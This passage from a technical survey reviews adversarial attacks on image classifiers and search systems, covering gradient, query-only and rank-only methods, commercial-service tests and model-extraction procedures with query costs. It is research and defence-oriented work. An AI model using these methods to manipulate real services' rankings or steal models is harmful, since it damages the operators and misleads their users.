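Their evidence supports the claim more strongly for rank than for top-1 success, which barely changed. A few large values can also dominate the mean rank. On Inception-v3, the true label was still first for 63.2% of images, although its mean rank of 13.4 suggests that it typically left the top ten. Perturbation size may also have contributed to the result, because Zhang and colleagues found that transfer rises with the ℓ2 norm, and perturbations under the same ℓ∞ limit can have different ℓ2 norms.

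Pushing the true label further down the ranking also gives the attack more margin against disturbances such as noise. When the experimenters added random noise to the attacked images, the true label's mean rank on ResNet-50 moved back up to 33 for Carlini-Wagner and 71 for cross-entropy, but only to 201 for the new loss.

### More damaging mistakes

Which wrong labels an attack produces can matter as much as the rank of the true label. Ozbulak, Van Messem and Pintor (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, studied adversarial examples that transferred between models and found that in 71% of cases the new label was among the five ranked highest for the unaltered image. Many of the untargeted errors they studied were between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, and might do little harm.

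*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposed counting only mistakes that cross from one broad category to another. In *Superclass Adversarial Attack*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2022) compared 20 ways of causing such mistakes. If the image shows a Persian cat, the attack must make the top label something other than a cat. Such errors are more serious but less plausible, so the goal is nearly the opposite of keeping the list of labels believable to avoid detection.

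With perturbations limited to 8/255, the best of these attacks reduced the share of CIFAR-100 images classified into the correct superclass from 87.5% to zero, while a standard untargeted attack reduced it to 26.5%. On ImageNet, where superclasses contain fewer than two classes on average, the standard attack reduced the share to 12.2%. Standard attacks therefore usually caused superclass misclassification in Kumano and colleagues' own experiments, although they write that such attacks "cannot cause superclass misclassification".

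Kumano and colleagues found that maximizing the sum of several labels' cross-entropies is a poor way to push those labels out. On CIFAR-100, it left 77.2% of images in the right category after 100 steps. They attribute the failure to conflicts between the terms. The derivative of the sum for a label $i$ in a category of $n$ labels is $np_i - 1$, so with five labels, the attack raises any label whose probability is above 0.2. If "Persian cat" starts at 0.9, the attack makes the network more confident in it, because the other four cat labels then become very unlikely and their cross-entropies grow. Losses that weight each label by its current probability avoid this problem, and the best of them reduced the share of images left in the right category to zero.

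*Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) uses a similar criterion for images generated from text instructions. An attack succeeds only if the predicted label falls outside a broad category in WordNet, a database of word meanings.

### Label sets that fit together

A careless attack on a multi-label system can produce contradictory labels, for example by removing "vehicle" but leaving "car". *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood, 2022) showed that a consistency check can catch such attacks.

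*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) starts from the labels the attacker wants to change and adds any others that must change with them. It arranges the labels in a tree, built mostly from WordNet, with "vehicle" above "car". A parent label may be present only if at least one of its children is. Removing "boat" might require removing "craft" and "vehicle" as well, unless the picture also contains a car.

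The attack then has to change this enlarged set without disturbing unrelated labels. Adding a second loss to hold those labels fixed works badly, because its gradient often points against that of the first. Mahmood and Elhamifar instead remove the part of the perturbation that would affect the other labels' loss. If $g$ is the gradient of that loss, they multiply the attack's direction by

$$I - \frac{gg^\top}{\|g\|^2},$$

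which leaves only movement at right angles to $g$. To a first approximation, the total loss on the other labels stays the same, although individual labels can still flip.

With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and one target label, the results on the model ML-GCN were:

| Image collection | Attack | Target changed | Target changed and output consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | Ordinary | 100% | 75.5% |
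| PASCAL VOC | Consistent | 100% | 99.4% |
| NUS-WIDE | Ordinary | 99.7% | 43.5% |
| NUS-WIDE | Consistent | 99.2% | 95.8% |

Requiring consistency thus barely lowered the success rate at this limit. But the attacker and the consistency check used the same tree, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would evade a detector with other rules. The comparison also gives no false-alarm rate for unaltered images, which matters because an unaltered photograph of a vehicle that isn't on the label list would break the tree's rules. These models output every label whose score passes a threshold, so the number of labels varies and the results don't carry over directly to a fixed top k.

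An operator may also suspect an attack on a top-k multi-label system if accuracy measures such as Precision@k fall sharply on some images. *When Measures are Unreliable* (Sun, Wang and Xu, 2023) therefore uses a loss designed to keep those measures from falling noticeably.

Newer work has mainly reduced the computation or model access that multi-label attacks need. *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2025) builds universal perturbations for a set of labels from components learned for each label, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of labels instead of exponentially. *MLA-CoE* (2026) attacks multi-label models using only their output labels.

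Choosing plausible labels can also make an attack easier. *Semantic Subgraph Extraction Attacks To Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that targeting similar classes reduced perturbation sizes by up to 41%. Zhang and Wu likewise found that lists resembling the true label were easier to reach.

### How much more a stricter goal costs

Hu and colleagues tested untargeted and chosen-set attacks on the same networks at the same k. The table gives the average ℓ2 norm divided by the number of pixels, in hundredths, with success rates in brackets.

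| Goal | COCO, k = 3 | COCO, k = 5 | COCO, k = 10 | PASCAL VOC, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 0.49 (100%) | 0.53 (100%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.51 (99.6%) |
| Chosen set: highest-scored wrong labels | 0.57 (100%) | 0.69 (99.9%) | 0.85 (99.8%) | 0.44 (96.6%) |
| Chosen set: random wrong labels | 0.99 (99.9%) | 1.18 (97.8%) | 1.28 (94.5%) | 0.59 (89.8%) |
| Chosen set: lowest-scored wrong labels | 1.14 (91.4%) | 1.25 (87.2%) | 1.30 (73.1%) | 0.66 (75.8%) |

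On COCO, targeting a random set of labels required a perturbation 2.0 to 2.2 times as large as an untargeted attack's. Targeting the highest-scored wrong labels required one 16% larger than the untargeted attack's at k = 3 and 44% larger at k = 10. The ratios for the lowest-scored labels are probably too small, because the averages leave out the images on which the attack failed.

In the PASCAL VOC column, forcing in the highest-scored wrong labels appears to take a smaller perturbation than merely removing the true ones. Any image that meets the first goal also meets the second, so for the same image the smallest perturbation that removes the true labels can't be the larger of the two. Either the untargeted search missed smaller perturbations, or the averages cover images of different difficulty.

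There appears to be no like-for-like comparison of ordered and unordered attacks. In principle, the smallest perturbation for an unordered set of five labels equals the smallest among its 120 possible orders, so fixing the order can only require an equal or larger perturbation. But the choice of attack method can easily have a larger effect than fixing the order. The Carlini-Wagner extension for ordered lists produced perturbations half the size of kFool's, even though it was designed for a much stricter goal.

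## Attacks that only query the model

Most of the attacks described so far compute gradients from the victim model's weights. An attacker who can only submit images and read the answers has to find out by trial which changes help. In this setting, "top-k" can refer to the attacker's goal, such as filling the first five places with chosen labels, or to the feedback the attacker gets, when a service shows only its five highest-ranked labels. Papers often blur these two meanings.

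*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) shows how to attack a classifier that reveals only its top k labels, but the goal is to change only the first label. GSBA$^K$, the black-box attack by Reza and colleagues, replaces the whole top K, but it needs the probabilities of all the classes. Neither paper shows that an attacker who sees only the top k labels can control all of them.

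### Four levels of feedback

Papers commonly divide query attacks into score-based and decision-based ones, as *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a proposal for a defense, does. Truncated lists fit this division badly, so it helps to distinguish four levels. For the lizard photograph from earlier, a service that shows two labels might return any of these:

| Feedback | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|
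| All scores | Agama 0.867, frilled lizard 0.117, shovel 0.016 |
| Top-k scores | Agama 0.867, frilled lizard 0.117 |
| Ranked labels | Agama, frilled lizard |
| Top label | Agama |

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers. They sorted the attacks that query the model by what it returns: only the top label, the top-k scores, or all the scores. They left out ranked labels without scores. They list more than 20 attacks that need only the top label, and even more that need all the scores. They found only one attack for top-k scores, by Ilyas and colleagues, although they think deployed classifiers are most likely to return this kind of feedback.

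Part of the reason may be that untargeted attacks don't require a special method. If the attacker only wants to move the top label out of first place, that label's score stays visible until the attack succeeds, so a method designed for full scores usually works unchanged. A targeted attack is harder because the target label usually starts outside the visible list.

### Starting from an image of the target

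When all the scores are visible, an attacker can estimate a gradient by experiment. Ilyas and colleagues do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a method for optimizing a function without computing its derivatives. They add a faint random pattern $u$ to the image, subtract the same pattern from the image, and compare the target's probability in the two cases. If adding the pattern gives the higher probability, the image should move in that direction. Averaging over $n$ patterns gives the estimate

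$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[P(t \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(t \mid x-\sigma u_i)\right]u_i,$$

where $t$ is the target label and $\sigma$ is the strength of the pattern. Testing every colour value separately would take 536,406 queries for one gradient of a 299 × 299 image. NES gives a much rougher estimate from about 50.

If the service shows only the top scores, $P(t \mid x)$ is missing for most targets and there is nothing to compare. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting at the other end, with a photograph that the classifier already gives the target label. To make a picture of skiers count as "dog", they start with a picture of a dog and turn it into the skiers:

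1. They clip the dog picture so that no colour value differs from the skier picture by more than 0.5.
2. They estimate the gradient of the "dog" score and take a step that raises it. If the step would push "dog" off the visible list, they try a shorter one.
3. They reduce the permitted difference from the skier picture slightly. If "dog" can't stay on the list, they undo the reduction and try a smaller one.
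4. They repeat the second and third steps until the difference is small enough and "dog" is in first place.

The target's score is visible throughout, because the attack never accepts an image for which the target has left the list.

### When only the order is visible

As the lizard example showed, a small change to the image can leave the ranking unchanged. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) describes the feedback as binary information when the model returns only its top label.

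Ilyas and colleagues replace the missing score with the target's average rank under noise. They first give the target points for its place on the list, then average the points over slightly altered copies of the image:

$$R(x) = k - \text{rank}(t \mid x), \qquad S(x) = \mathbb{E}_\delta\left[R(x+\delta)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is random noise of at most 0.001 per colour value. If ranks start at zero, first place earns $k$ points, the last visible place earns one and an absent label earns none. (The paper defines ranks as starting at one, but its procedure for $k = 1$ only makes sense if they start at zero.)

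Suppose the service shows five labels and the target is third, which earns three points, while second place would earn four. The attacker tries two changes, A and B, and the target stays third after both. The attacker then submits ten noisy copies of each altered image. With change A, the target is third in nine copies and second in one, for an average of 3.1 points. With change B, it is third in six and second in four, for an average of 3.4. Change B has brought the target closer to second place, even though its rank in the altered image without noise is the same. The attacker can then use the average in place of the probability in the procedure for top-k scores.

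These results are for random targets on the ImageNet network Inception-v3, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, or about 13/255. The last column is calculated from a price that Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

| Feedback | Success rate | Median queries | Cost of a median attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| Top label with its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
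| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

The attack still worked without the scores, but it needed 54 times as many queries. That factor is close to the 50 noisy copies that the attack used for each average, so the search itself took about as many steps as before.

Both restricted tests used $k = 1$, so they don't show how much a longer list helps, although the method can use one. *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, tested a longer list. With the top ten probabilities visible, the attack succeeded 95.5% of the time and needed 104,342 queries on average, 4.2 times the 24,780 needed when all the probabilities were visible. In the later version, with only one probability visible, the ratio between the median query counts was 4.3.

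This is weak evidence because the two versions differ in other ways, but it suggests that nine more scores helped very little. That is probably because the attack uses only the target label's score, so a longer list only lets the target fall further in rank before it drops off the list.

### Tests on live image services

Ilyas and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, which returned up to ten labels with confidence scores that weren't probabilities. Google didn't publish the full list of possible labels. Ilyas and colleagues made the service label a photograph of skiers "dog", with a score of 91%. They limited the perturbation to an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1, more than three times the usual visibility threshold.

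The attack reached its goal, but someone reading the whole output might well have been suspicious. The labels after "dog" and "dog like mammal" were "snow" (84%), "arctic" (70%), "winter" (67%) and four more, most of which suited a ski slope.

In the 2017 version, Ilyas and colleagues also tried a broader attack on a photograph that the service labelled "weapon" and "firearm". They minimized the highest score of any label related to guns. This is close to an untargeted attack on an image with several true labels, because lowering one gun label's score is useless if another stays high. Both tests show that the method can work on a commercial system with truncated output, but one image per goal is too few to estimate how often it would.

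Du, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Query Efficient Black-box Attacks*, dropped the requirement that the altered image resemble anything. Someone trying to unlock a face-recognition system, for example, may not care what the picture looks like. Their attack starts with a plain grey image and adds a small noise pattern tiled across it, which leaves far fewer values to search over. When they could see the probability of every class, they made Inception-v3 output each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using an average of 1,701 queries.

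For services that return truncated lists, the attack first pushes the label for "nothing recognized" out of the visible results, then picks a label that has appeared there and raises it to the top. On Baidu's animal-identification service, removing "non-animal" from the top five took 1,500 queries. Lifting "purple heron" from fifth place to first took another 2,400, with a score of only 0.042. After 3,000 more queries, its score was 0.243, about ten times that of the runner-up. On Clarifai's food detector, the attack raised "apple" from thirteenth place to a score of 90% in about 5,000 queries, which cost about $6 at the quoted price.

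These attacks seem to take little effort partly because the goal is easier. The attacker chose a target from labels the service was already showing, and the final images look like repeated texture, so a person checking them would notice something was wrong.

### When a label-only attack beats one that sees scores

In their survey, Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to top-k scores. The original attack, a strong method for full scores, adds blocks of noise at random places and keeps the ones that help. Like the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, the adapted version starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves toward the original image. A threshold on the attack's loss determines when to move closer. A fixed threshold worked badly, so they started with a small one and halved it whenever ten iterations in a row failed to find a useful image closer to the original.

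One comparison covered three targeted attacks, with a limit of 100,000 queries and only the top label's score visible. The adapted Square Attack clearly beat the method of Ilyas and colleagues as the number of queries grew. But for most query counts it did worse than SignFlip, which uses only the top label. SignFlip keeps the target in first place and uses its queries to reduce the perturbation.

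An attacker who sees the scores can ignore them and run SignFlip, so the best possible attack with scores is at least as good as the best one without them. The result therefore shows that existing methods use the scores badly. One possible reason is that they use queries to make the classifier more confident in the target, which the attacker doesn't need as long as the target stays on top.

According to Suya and colleagues, attacks with access to all of a model's scores succeed almost every time within 10,000 queries, while the best label-only attack succeeds about 20% of the time. There ought to be something useful between these extremes, but the researchers' first attempts suggest that adding a score to a label-only attack isn't straightforward.

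The experiment also doesn't test the main advantage of a longer list. With $k = 1$, the attacker can see the target's score only while the target ranks first. With five visible scores, the target could drop to fifth while the image moves closer to the original, then return to first. Whether that saves queries is still an open question, as is the value of the other four scores, which show how far the target has to rise.

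### GSBA$^K$: replacing several labels

Forcing several labels into the top K is harder than forcing one, because a change that raises one target may lower another. Reza and colleagues handle this with a three-stage attack that checks how each random pattern affects every target separately.

The attack first estimates a direction that raises the targets in the ranking and moves the original image in that direction until the targets fill the top K. It then runs a binary search between this image and the original to find a point on the decision boundary, where the attack only just succeeds.

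Second, the attack tests random patterns around the boundary point. If a pattern keeps the targets in the top K, its weight is the number of targets whose probability rose, multiplied by their total rise. Reza and colleagues give an example with three targets whose probabilities start at 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12. All three patterns below keep them in the top three, so their weights follow from the formula.

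| Pattern | New probabilities | Targets that rose | Total rise | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.09, 0.07, 0.11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.09, 0.07, 0.15 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Third | 0.11, 0.09, 0.13 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The third pattern counts three times as much as the second because it raises all three targets, although the total rise is the same. If a pattern pushes a target out of the top K, the attack counts the falls instead and uses the pattern in reverse. The patterns contain only low frequencies, which reduces the 150,528 values of an image to 9,408.

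Third, the attack searches along a semicircle between the original image and the current point for a boundary point closer to the original. The semicircle lies in the plane that contains both images and the estimated gradient. If the boundary in that plane were a straight line, its nearest point to the original would lie on this semicircle. Real boundaries are curved, so the attack repeats the second and third stages until it runs out of queries.

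Even the first stage takes many queries. For five targets on ResNet-50, reaching the boundary took a median of about 5,700 queries, and the perturbation at that point had a median ℓ2 norm of 17. For one target, it took about 1,800 queries and the norm was 9.8. A simpler estimate that uses only the least likely target took about 7,400 queries for five targets, so the weighting reduces the number of queries by nearly a quarter.

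Reza and colleagues compared the complete attack with their own adaptation of the Square Attack. They gave untargeted attacks an ℓ2 limit of 2 and 30,000 queries, and targeted attacks an ℓ2 limit of 4 and 40,000 queries. These are the success rates on ResNet-50.

| Labels | Untargeted, Square | Untargeted, GSBA$^K$ | Targeted, Square | Targeted, GSBA$^K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.3% | 99.3% | 79.6% | 98.6% |
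| 2 | 85.0% | 97.2% | 52.4% | 92.0% |
| 3 | 72.3% | 93.9% | 31.8% | 78.8% |
| 4 | 66.8% | 92.6% | 19.7% | 63.4% |

GSBA$^K$'s lead grows with the number of labels. With only 1,000 queries, the Square Attack was sometimes slightly ahead in the untargeted tests.

The baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. When there are several target classes, its loss compares the least likely target with the most likely non-target class. Reza and colleagues tried the same comparison in the first stage of their own attack and dropped it because it often failed to reach the boundary. Part of the gap could therefore come from the loss rather than the boundary search.

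The targeted results also depend on how the experimenters chose the target labels. For each attack on ImageNet, they used the classifier's top K labels for a second photograph. The classifier therefore already produces each target set for at least one natural image, and the labels in a set probably fit together better than random ones. An attacker with the second photograph could also start from it, as Ilyas and colleagues do, and would then see all the target labels from the beginning.

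On the PASCAL VOC collection, which has 20 classes, they did test random sets. The classifier was an Inception-v3 network trained to output two labels per image. With two targets, 40,000 queries and an ℓ2 limit of 8, the success rates were:

| Two targets | Square | GSBA$^K$ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scored wrong labels | 87% | 93% |
| Random wrong labels | 46% | 69% |
| Lowest-scored wrong labels | 21% | 75% |

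GSBA$^K$ did slightly better on the lowest-scored labels than on random ones, but with 100 images a difference of six points could easily be due to chance.

Targeted attacks soon become impractical as the list gets longer. On ResNet-50, with an ℓ2 limit of 20, they succeeded on 98% of images for five labels, 69% for ten and 11% for twenty. A change of that size is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 13 steps out of 255. White-box attacks produce ordered lists of twenty labels with much smaller changes.

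All these successes ignore order. For four labels, any of the 24 possible orders counts, and nothing in the weights favors one over another.

Reza and colleagues mention search engines and services such as Google Cloud Vision to explain why top-K attacks matter, but their attack, as described, couldn't run on Google's service. The method needs the probabilities of its targets, and at the start of a targeted attack, most targets are far below the visible part of the list.

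The untargeted version comes closer because it compares the true label with the K-th highest wrong label. While the true label is in the top K, that wrong label is in place K + 1, just outside a list of length K. One more visible score might therefore be nearly enough, but Reza and colleagues don't test this.

### Reordering image-search results

The closest query-only counterpart to an ordered attack comes from image search. In *Practical Relative Order Attack in Deep Ranking*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered a query photograph so that a shopping service listed chosen products in a different order. A seller could put such a photograph on a web page so that shoppers who searched with it would see the seller's product above a competitor's.

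The goal is looser than that of an ordered top-k attack, because other products may appear between the chosen ones. It can still be impossible to achieve. The search engine represents each image as a point and ranks products by their distance from the query, so if three products lie on a straight line, no query can rank the middle one last of the three.

Zhou and colleagues assume that the attacker sees a truncated list without scores. Their measure, short-range ranking correlation, is the average over all pairs of chosen products. A pair counts as +1 if it is in the wanted order, and −1 if it is in the wrong order or includes a product missing from the list.

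Suppose the attacker wants the order A, C, B and the list shows A, X, B, C. A is correctly placed before both C and B, but C and B are in the wrong order, so the average is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If C then drops off the list, only the pair A and B still scores +1, and the average falls to (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or −0.33. An attacker can feed this average to a gradient estimator such as NES, even though it changes in jumps.

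The experiments used random target orders and 1,000 queries per attack. The table shows results on Stanford Online Products, a collection of product photographs, for attacks using SPSA, an estimator similar to NES, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. It converts the correlations into the share of pairs that were visible and in the wanted order. Without an attack, this share would average about 50%.

| Chosen products | Whole ranking visible | 50 results visible | Only as many results as chosen products |
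|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64% | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| 25 | 61% | 57% | 51% |

These shifts are modest, and an average of 64% is far from full control of a list. Full access helped on this collection, where the white-box version reached 72% for five products. It made little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothes, where the white-box version reached 71% and the query version 70% with 50 visible results.

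In the table, the attacker's feedback and goal change together. A shorter visible list gives the attacker less information, but it also makes the test stricter because every product that falls off the list counts as a failure. A perfect result in the last column would mean keeping exactly the same products on top in the chosen order, which is an ordered top-k attack. The experimenters could have separated the two effects by hiding part of the ranking from the attacker and still scoring the result on all of it.

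A larger perturbation can also make this attack less effective. With NES, five products and 50 visible results, raising the perturbation limit from 4/255 to 16/255 lowered the share from 64% to 58%, because the altered query drifted so far that the chosen products dropped off the list.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on JD SnapShop, the image search of a large Chinese retailer. The service returned 50 products without usable scores and allowed each user 500 queries a day. In the example they showcase, they reversed the order of the products ranked second to fifth for a photograph of traditional clothing. The attack took 200 queries and changed no colour value by more than 1/255.

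In a larger test, they allowed 100 queries per attack. With ten chosen products, the mean correlation over 200 attacks was 0.187, so about 59% of pairs were in the wanted order. With 25 products, the mean was 0.039, or about 52% of pairs. For ten products, the correlations of individual attacks ranged from −0.511 to 0.822. An attacker who sees only ranks can therefore manipulate the service, but can't rely on getting a particular order with so few queries.

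### More recent uses of rank alone

*Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (2023) proves a convergence result for an algorithm that uses rankings instead of scores. The algorithm makes several random variations of an input and obtains a ranking of the best ones. It then takes the difference between the two variations in every pair whose order is known, and averages these differences to estimate the gradient.

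That algorithm uses a ranking of different inputs, while a classifier ranks different labels for one input. An attacker could produce a ranking of inputs by submitting many altered images and sorting them by the target label's rank. But if the classifier returns only five labels, most images would tie, and the attacker would again need to average over noise to separate them.

*GraphRAG-LTM* (2026) applies rank-only feedback to a newer kind of system, which retrieves passages of text using a graph of linked facts and gives them to a language model. The attacker tries to lower the rank of the passages that the original query would retrieve, or to push them off the list. With K visible results, a passage at rank $r$ gets $\max(K - r + 1, 0)$ points. This is the score of Ilyas and colleagues with ranks that start at one, but here the attacker tries to lower it. In a list of ten, a passage that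 falls from second place to eighth goes from nine points to three.

The attack replaces words in the query with synonyms, one at a time. It keeps a replacement if the passage-weighted total falls and the new query is still similar enough to the original. It stops when no single replacement lowers the total. It can therefore miss two replacements that would together move a passage, because the first alone may bring the passage close to a lower rank without changing the visible order. Ilyas and colleagues' noise averaging detects this kind of hidden progress in images, but needs about 50 times as many queries.

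## Surrogates distilled from classifiers and recommenders

An attacker who searches by querying the victim model has to start again with each new image. Training a local copy can also take millions of queries, but the attacker makes them only once. Attacks built on the copy still have to transfer to the victim, so the copy must resemble the victim in whatever way the attack depends on.

### The basic procedure

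Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced the procedure for a victim that returns only a label:

1. Collect a small set of inputs of the right kind, such as ten handwritten examples of each digit.
2. Submit them to the victim and record its answers.
3. Train a local copy on the inputs and answers.
4. Use the copy to make a new variant of each input, and add the variants to the set.
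5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few times, then build adversarial examples on the copy and submit them to the victim.

If the victim model returns a ranked list, the attacker records the whole list in step 2 and trains the copy on it with a loss suited to ranked lists.

Step 4 determines which queries the attacker spends money on. If the victim gave input $x$ the label $y$, and $F_y$ is the copy's score for that label, the variant is

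$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_y(x)\right).$$

This moves every pixel by $\lambda$ in the direction that changes the score fastest, because the victim's outputs there are the most useful for training the copy. The set doubles in size each round. Papernot and colleagues also tried random noise as queries, but the copies didn't learn from it.

They tested the method on MetaMind, an online service that trained classifiers on data its customers uploaded. They uploaded MNIST digits and got access to a classifier with 94.97% accuracy, whose weights they couldn't see. Starting from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, they trained a copy on 6,400 inputs. The copy's accuracy was only 67.00%, yet 78.72% of the adversarial examples built on it fooled MetaMind's model. A copy that started from 150 real MNIST digits had 81.20% accuracy, and 84.24% of its adversarial examples fooled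 the model. The perturbations were large, changing each pixel by up to 0.3 (the ℓ∞ limit), or about 77 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, but the digits remained readable.

Since then, the main change has been the source of the queries. Some attackers use large public image collections, and others train a second network to generate queries. The goal has often changed too. *D-ADD* (2025), which proposes a defense against model stealing, notes that copies built for adversarial attacks approximate the victim's decision boundaries and are much less accurate than copies meant to replace the victim. The older procedures are still in use. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses a public-image method from 2018 and plain training on returned probabilities in its experiments.

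### What a shorter output leaves out

Suppose a victim with 1,000 classes gives the top three labels for a photograph probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The copy can learn the following from that photograph:

| Output | Information for the copy |
|---|---|
| All probabilities | A value for each of the 1,000 classes |
| Top-3 probabilities | Three values; the other 997 classes share 0.1 |
| Top-3 labels in order | 2,994 of 499,500 pairwise comparisons, with no distances |
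| Top label | 999 pairwise comparisons |

With top-3 probabilities, the attacker has to decide what to do with the missing 0.1. Setting the other classes to zero is simple, but the usual cross-entropy loss then reaches its minimum when the copy outputs 0.667, 0.222 and 0.111, so the copy learns that the other 997 classes are impossible. Spreading the 0.1 evenly gives each of them about 0.0001, which is also wrong, because some are surely likelier than others. A third option is to treat them as one combined class:

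$$L = -0.6\log q_1 - 0.2\log q_2 - 0.1\log q_3 - 0.1\log(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3),$$

where $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ are the copy's probabilities for the three labels. This loss teaches nothing false, but it leaves the copy to guess how to divide the 0.1.

The probabilities missing from a top-3 output matter most to an attacker who wants the victim to predict a particular wrong label. If shovel has a probability of 0.001 and reel has 0.00001, their logits differ by 4.6, so reel's logit has to rise much further to become the highest. An output that omits both labels hides this difference. A top-3 output hides less probability when the victim is confident, since a first label at 0.99 leaves only 0.01 for all the others. But attackers often query with images that belong to none of the victim's classes, and the victim's probabilities for those are likely to be more spread out.

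### Copy quality at different values of k

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) measured the effect of truncation. Their attacker has none of the victim model's training data and queries the model with public photographs. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), which studies the same attack, the attacker doesn't need to know what the victim's output classes mean.

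Copies of four classifiers, trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and the victims' full probabilities for them, reached 82% to 96% of the victims' accuracy. One victim recognized 200 bird species, only about 1% of which were among the ImageNet classes. Its copy still identified 68.0% of the test birds, compared with the victim's 76.5%. At the $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries that Orekondy and colleagues quote for commercial services, 60,000 queries would cost $60 to $120.

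They then shortened the output of a classifier with 256 classes and set the missing probabilities to zero. The table shows the copy's accuracy relative to that of a copy trained on the full output.

| Output | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|
| All probabilities, rounded to two decimals | 0.99 |
| Top five probabilities | 0.96 |
| Top two probabilities | 0.91 |
| Top label only | 0.76–0.84 |

Most of the loss comes from reducing the output to a single label, and keeping five of the 256 probabilities is nearly as good as keeping all of them. Rounding does even less harm, although it sets every probability below 0.005 to zero, probably because it keeps a few classes when the victim is confident and dozens when it isn't.

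The experiment doesn't show how much the ranking itself contributes, because going from the top label to the top two probabilities adds both a second label and two scores. A test of ranked labels without scores would separate these effects, and it would match what many services return. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) had already shown that leaving out confidence values doesn't prevent extraction, but it also compared outputs with scores to outputs without them.

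An attacker can recover part of a hidden ranking by covering part of an image and submitting it again. *Black-Box Dissector* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a photograph that a bird classifier labels "Anna hummingbird" with a probability of 0.136, just ahead of "common yellowthroat" at 0.117. If the service returns only the top label, the attacker can't see the second. The attacker uses the surrogate to estimate which part of the picture produced the hummingbird label, covers that part with noise and resubmits the picture. If the label changes, the attacker has learned another class that the classifier associates with the photograph. If it doesn't, the surrogate's estimate was wrong, and training the surrogate on both versions of the picture helps correct it.

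With 30,000 label-only queries, this method's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 80.47% accuracy, compared with 75.62% for the best earlier method tested. Without the targeted erasing, the accuracy was 76.12%. An attacker can therefore still find the second label when a defender hides it, but needs more queries to do so.

### Generated queries

Data-free extraction trains a student without real images, using queries produced by a generator network. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), the student learns to match the victim's outputs on the generated images, while the generator learns to produce images on which the two models' outputs differ. Training the generator requires the victim's gradient, which attackers can estimate with extra queries, provided the victim returns probabilities.

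Beetham, Kardan and colleagues (2023), in *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing*, avoid the estimate by training two students, $S_1$ and $S_2$, on the same victim $T$. The generator looks for images on which the students disagree. By the triangle inequality,

$$\|S_1(x) - S_2(x)\| \leq \|S_1(x) - T(x)\| + \|S_2(x) - T(x)\|,$$

so whenever the students disagree, at least one of them must differ from the victim. The attacker has both students' weights, so no gradient estimate is needed, and the method also works with labels alone.

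| Victim's task | Classes | Victim's accuracy | Copy from all probabilities | Copy from top label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 10 | 96.2% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 97.2% | 96.4% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.5% | 91.3% | 78.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 78.0% | 45.3% | 9.8% |

Some copies hardly depend on the longer output, while others depend on it almost entirely. The number of classes doesn't explain this by itself, since the copy of the traffic-sign model lost much less than the copy of the CIFAR-10 model. Digits and signs have simple, standard shapes, which may be easier for a generator to produce than animals and vehicles.

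Better queries can make up for a shorter output. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, train a generator to imitate a set of example images while covering all the victim's classes evenly. These are the accuracies of their copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier:

| Examples for the generator | All probabilities, 20 million queries | Top label, 8 million queries |
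|---|---|---|
| Random grey-scale shapes | 91.2% | 84.5% |
| Photographs of 40 unrelated classes | 94.0% | 92.1% |

With photographs to imitate, the label-only copy did slightly better than the copy trained on full probabilities and random shapes, with fewer than half as many queries. On CIFAR-100, switching from shapes to photographs raised the label-only copy's accuracy from 43.6% to 72.8%. An attacker who can find ordinary photographs therefore seems to lose fairly little when the service hides its probabilities.

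Eight million queries would still cost $8,000 to $16,000 at the prices Orekondy and colleagues quote, and these victim models classify tiny images into at most 100 classes. Beetham and colleagues themselves say that current data-free methods are very limited in scaling to more valuable problems.

### Does a more accurate copy give better transfer?

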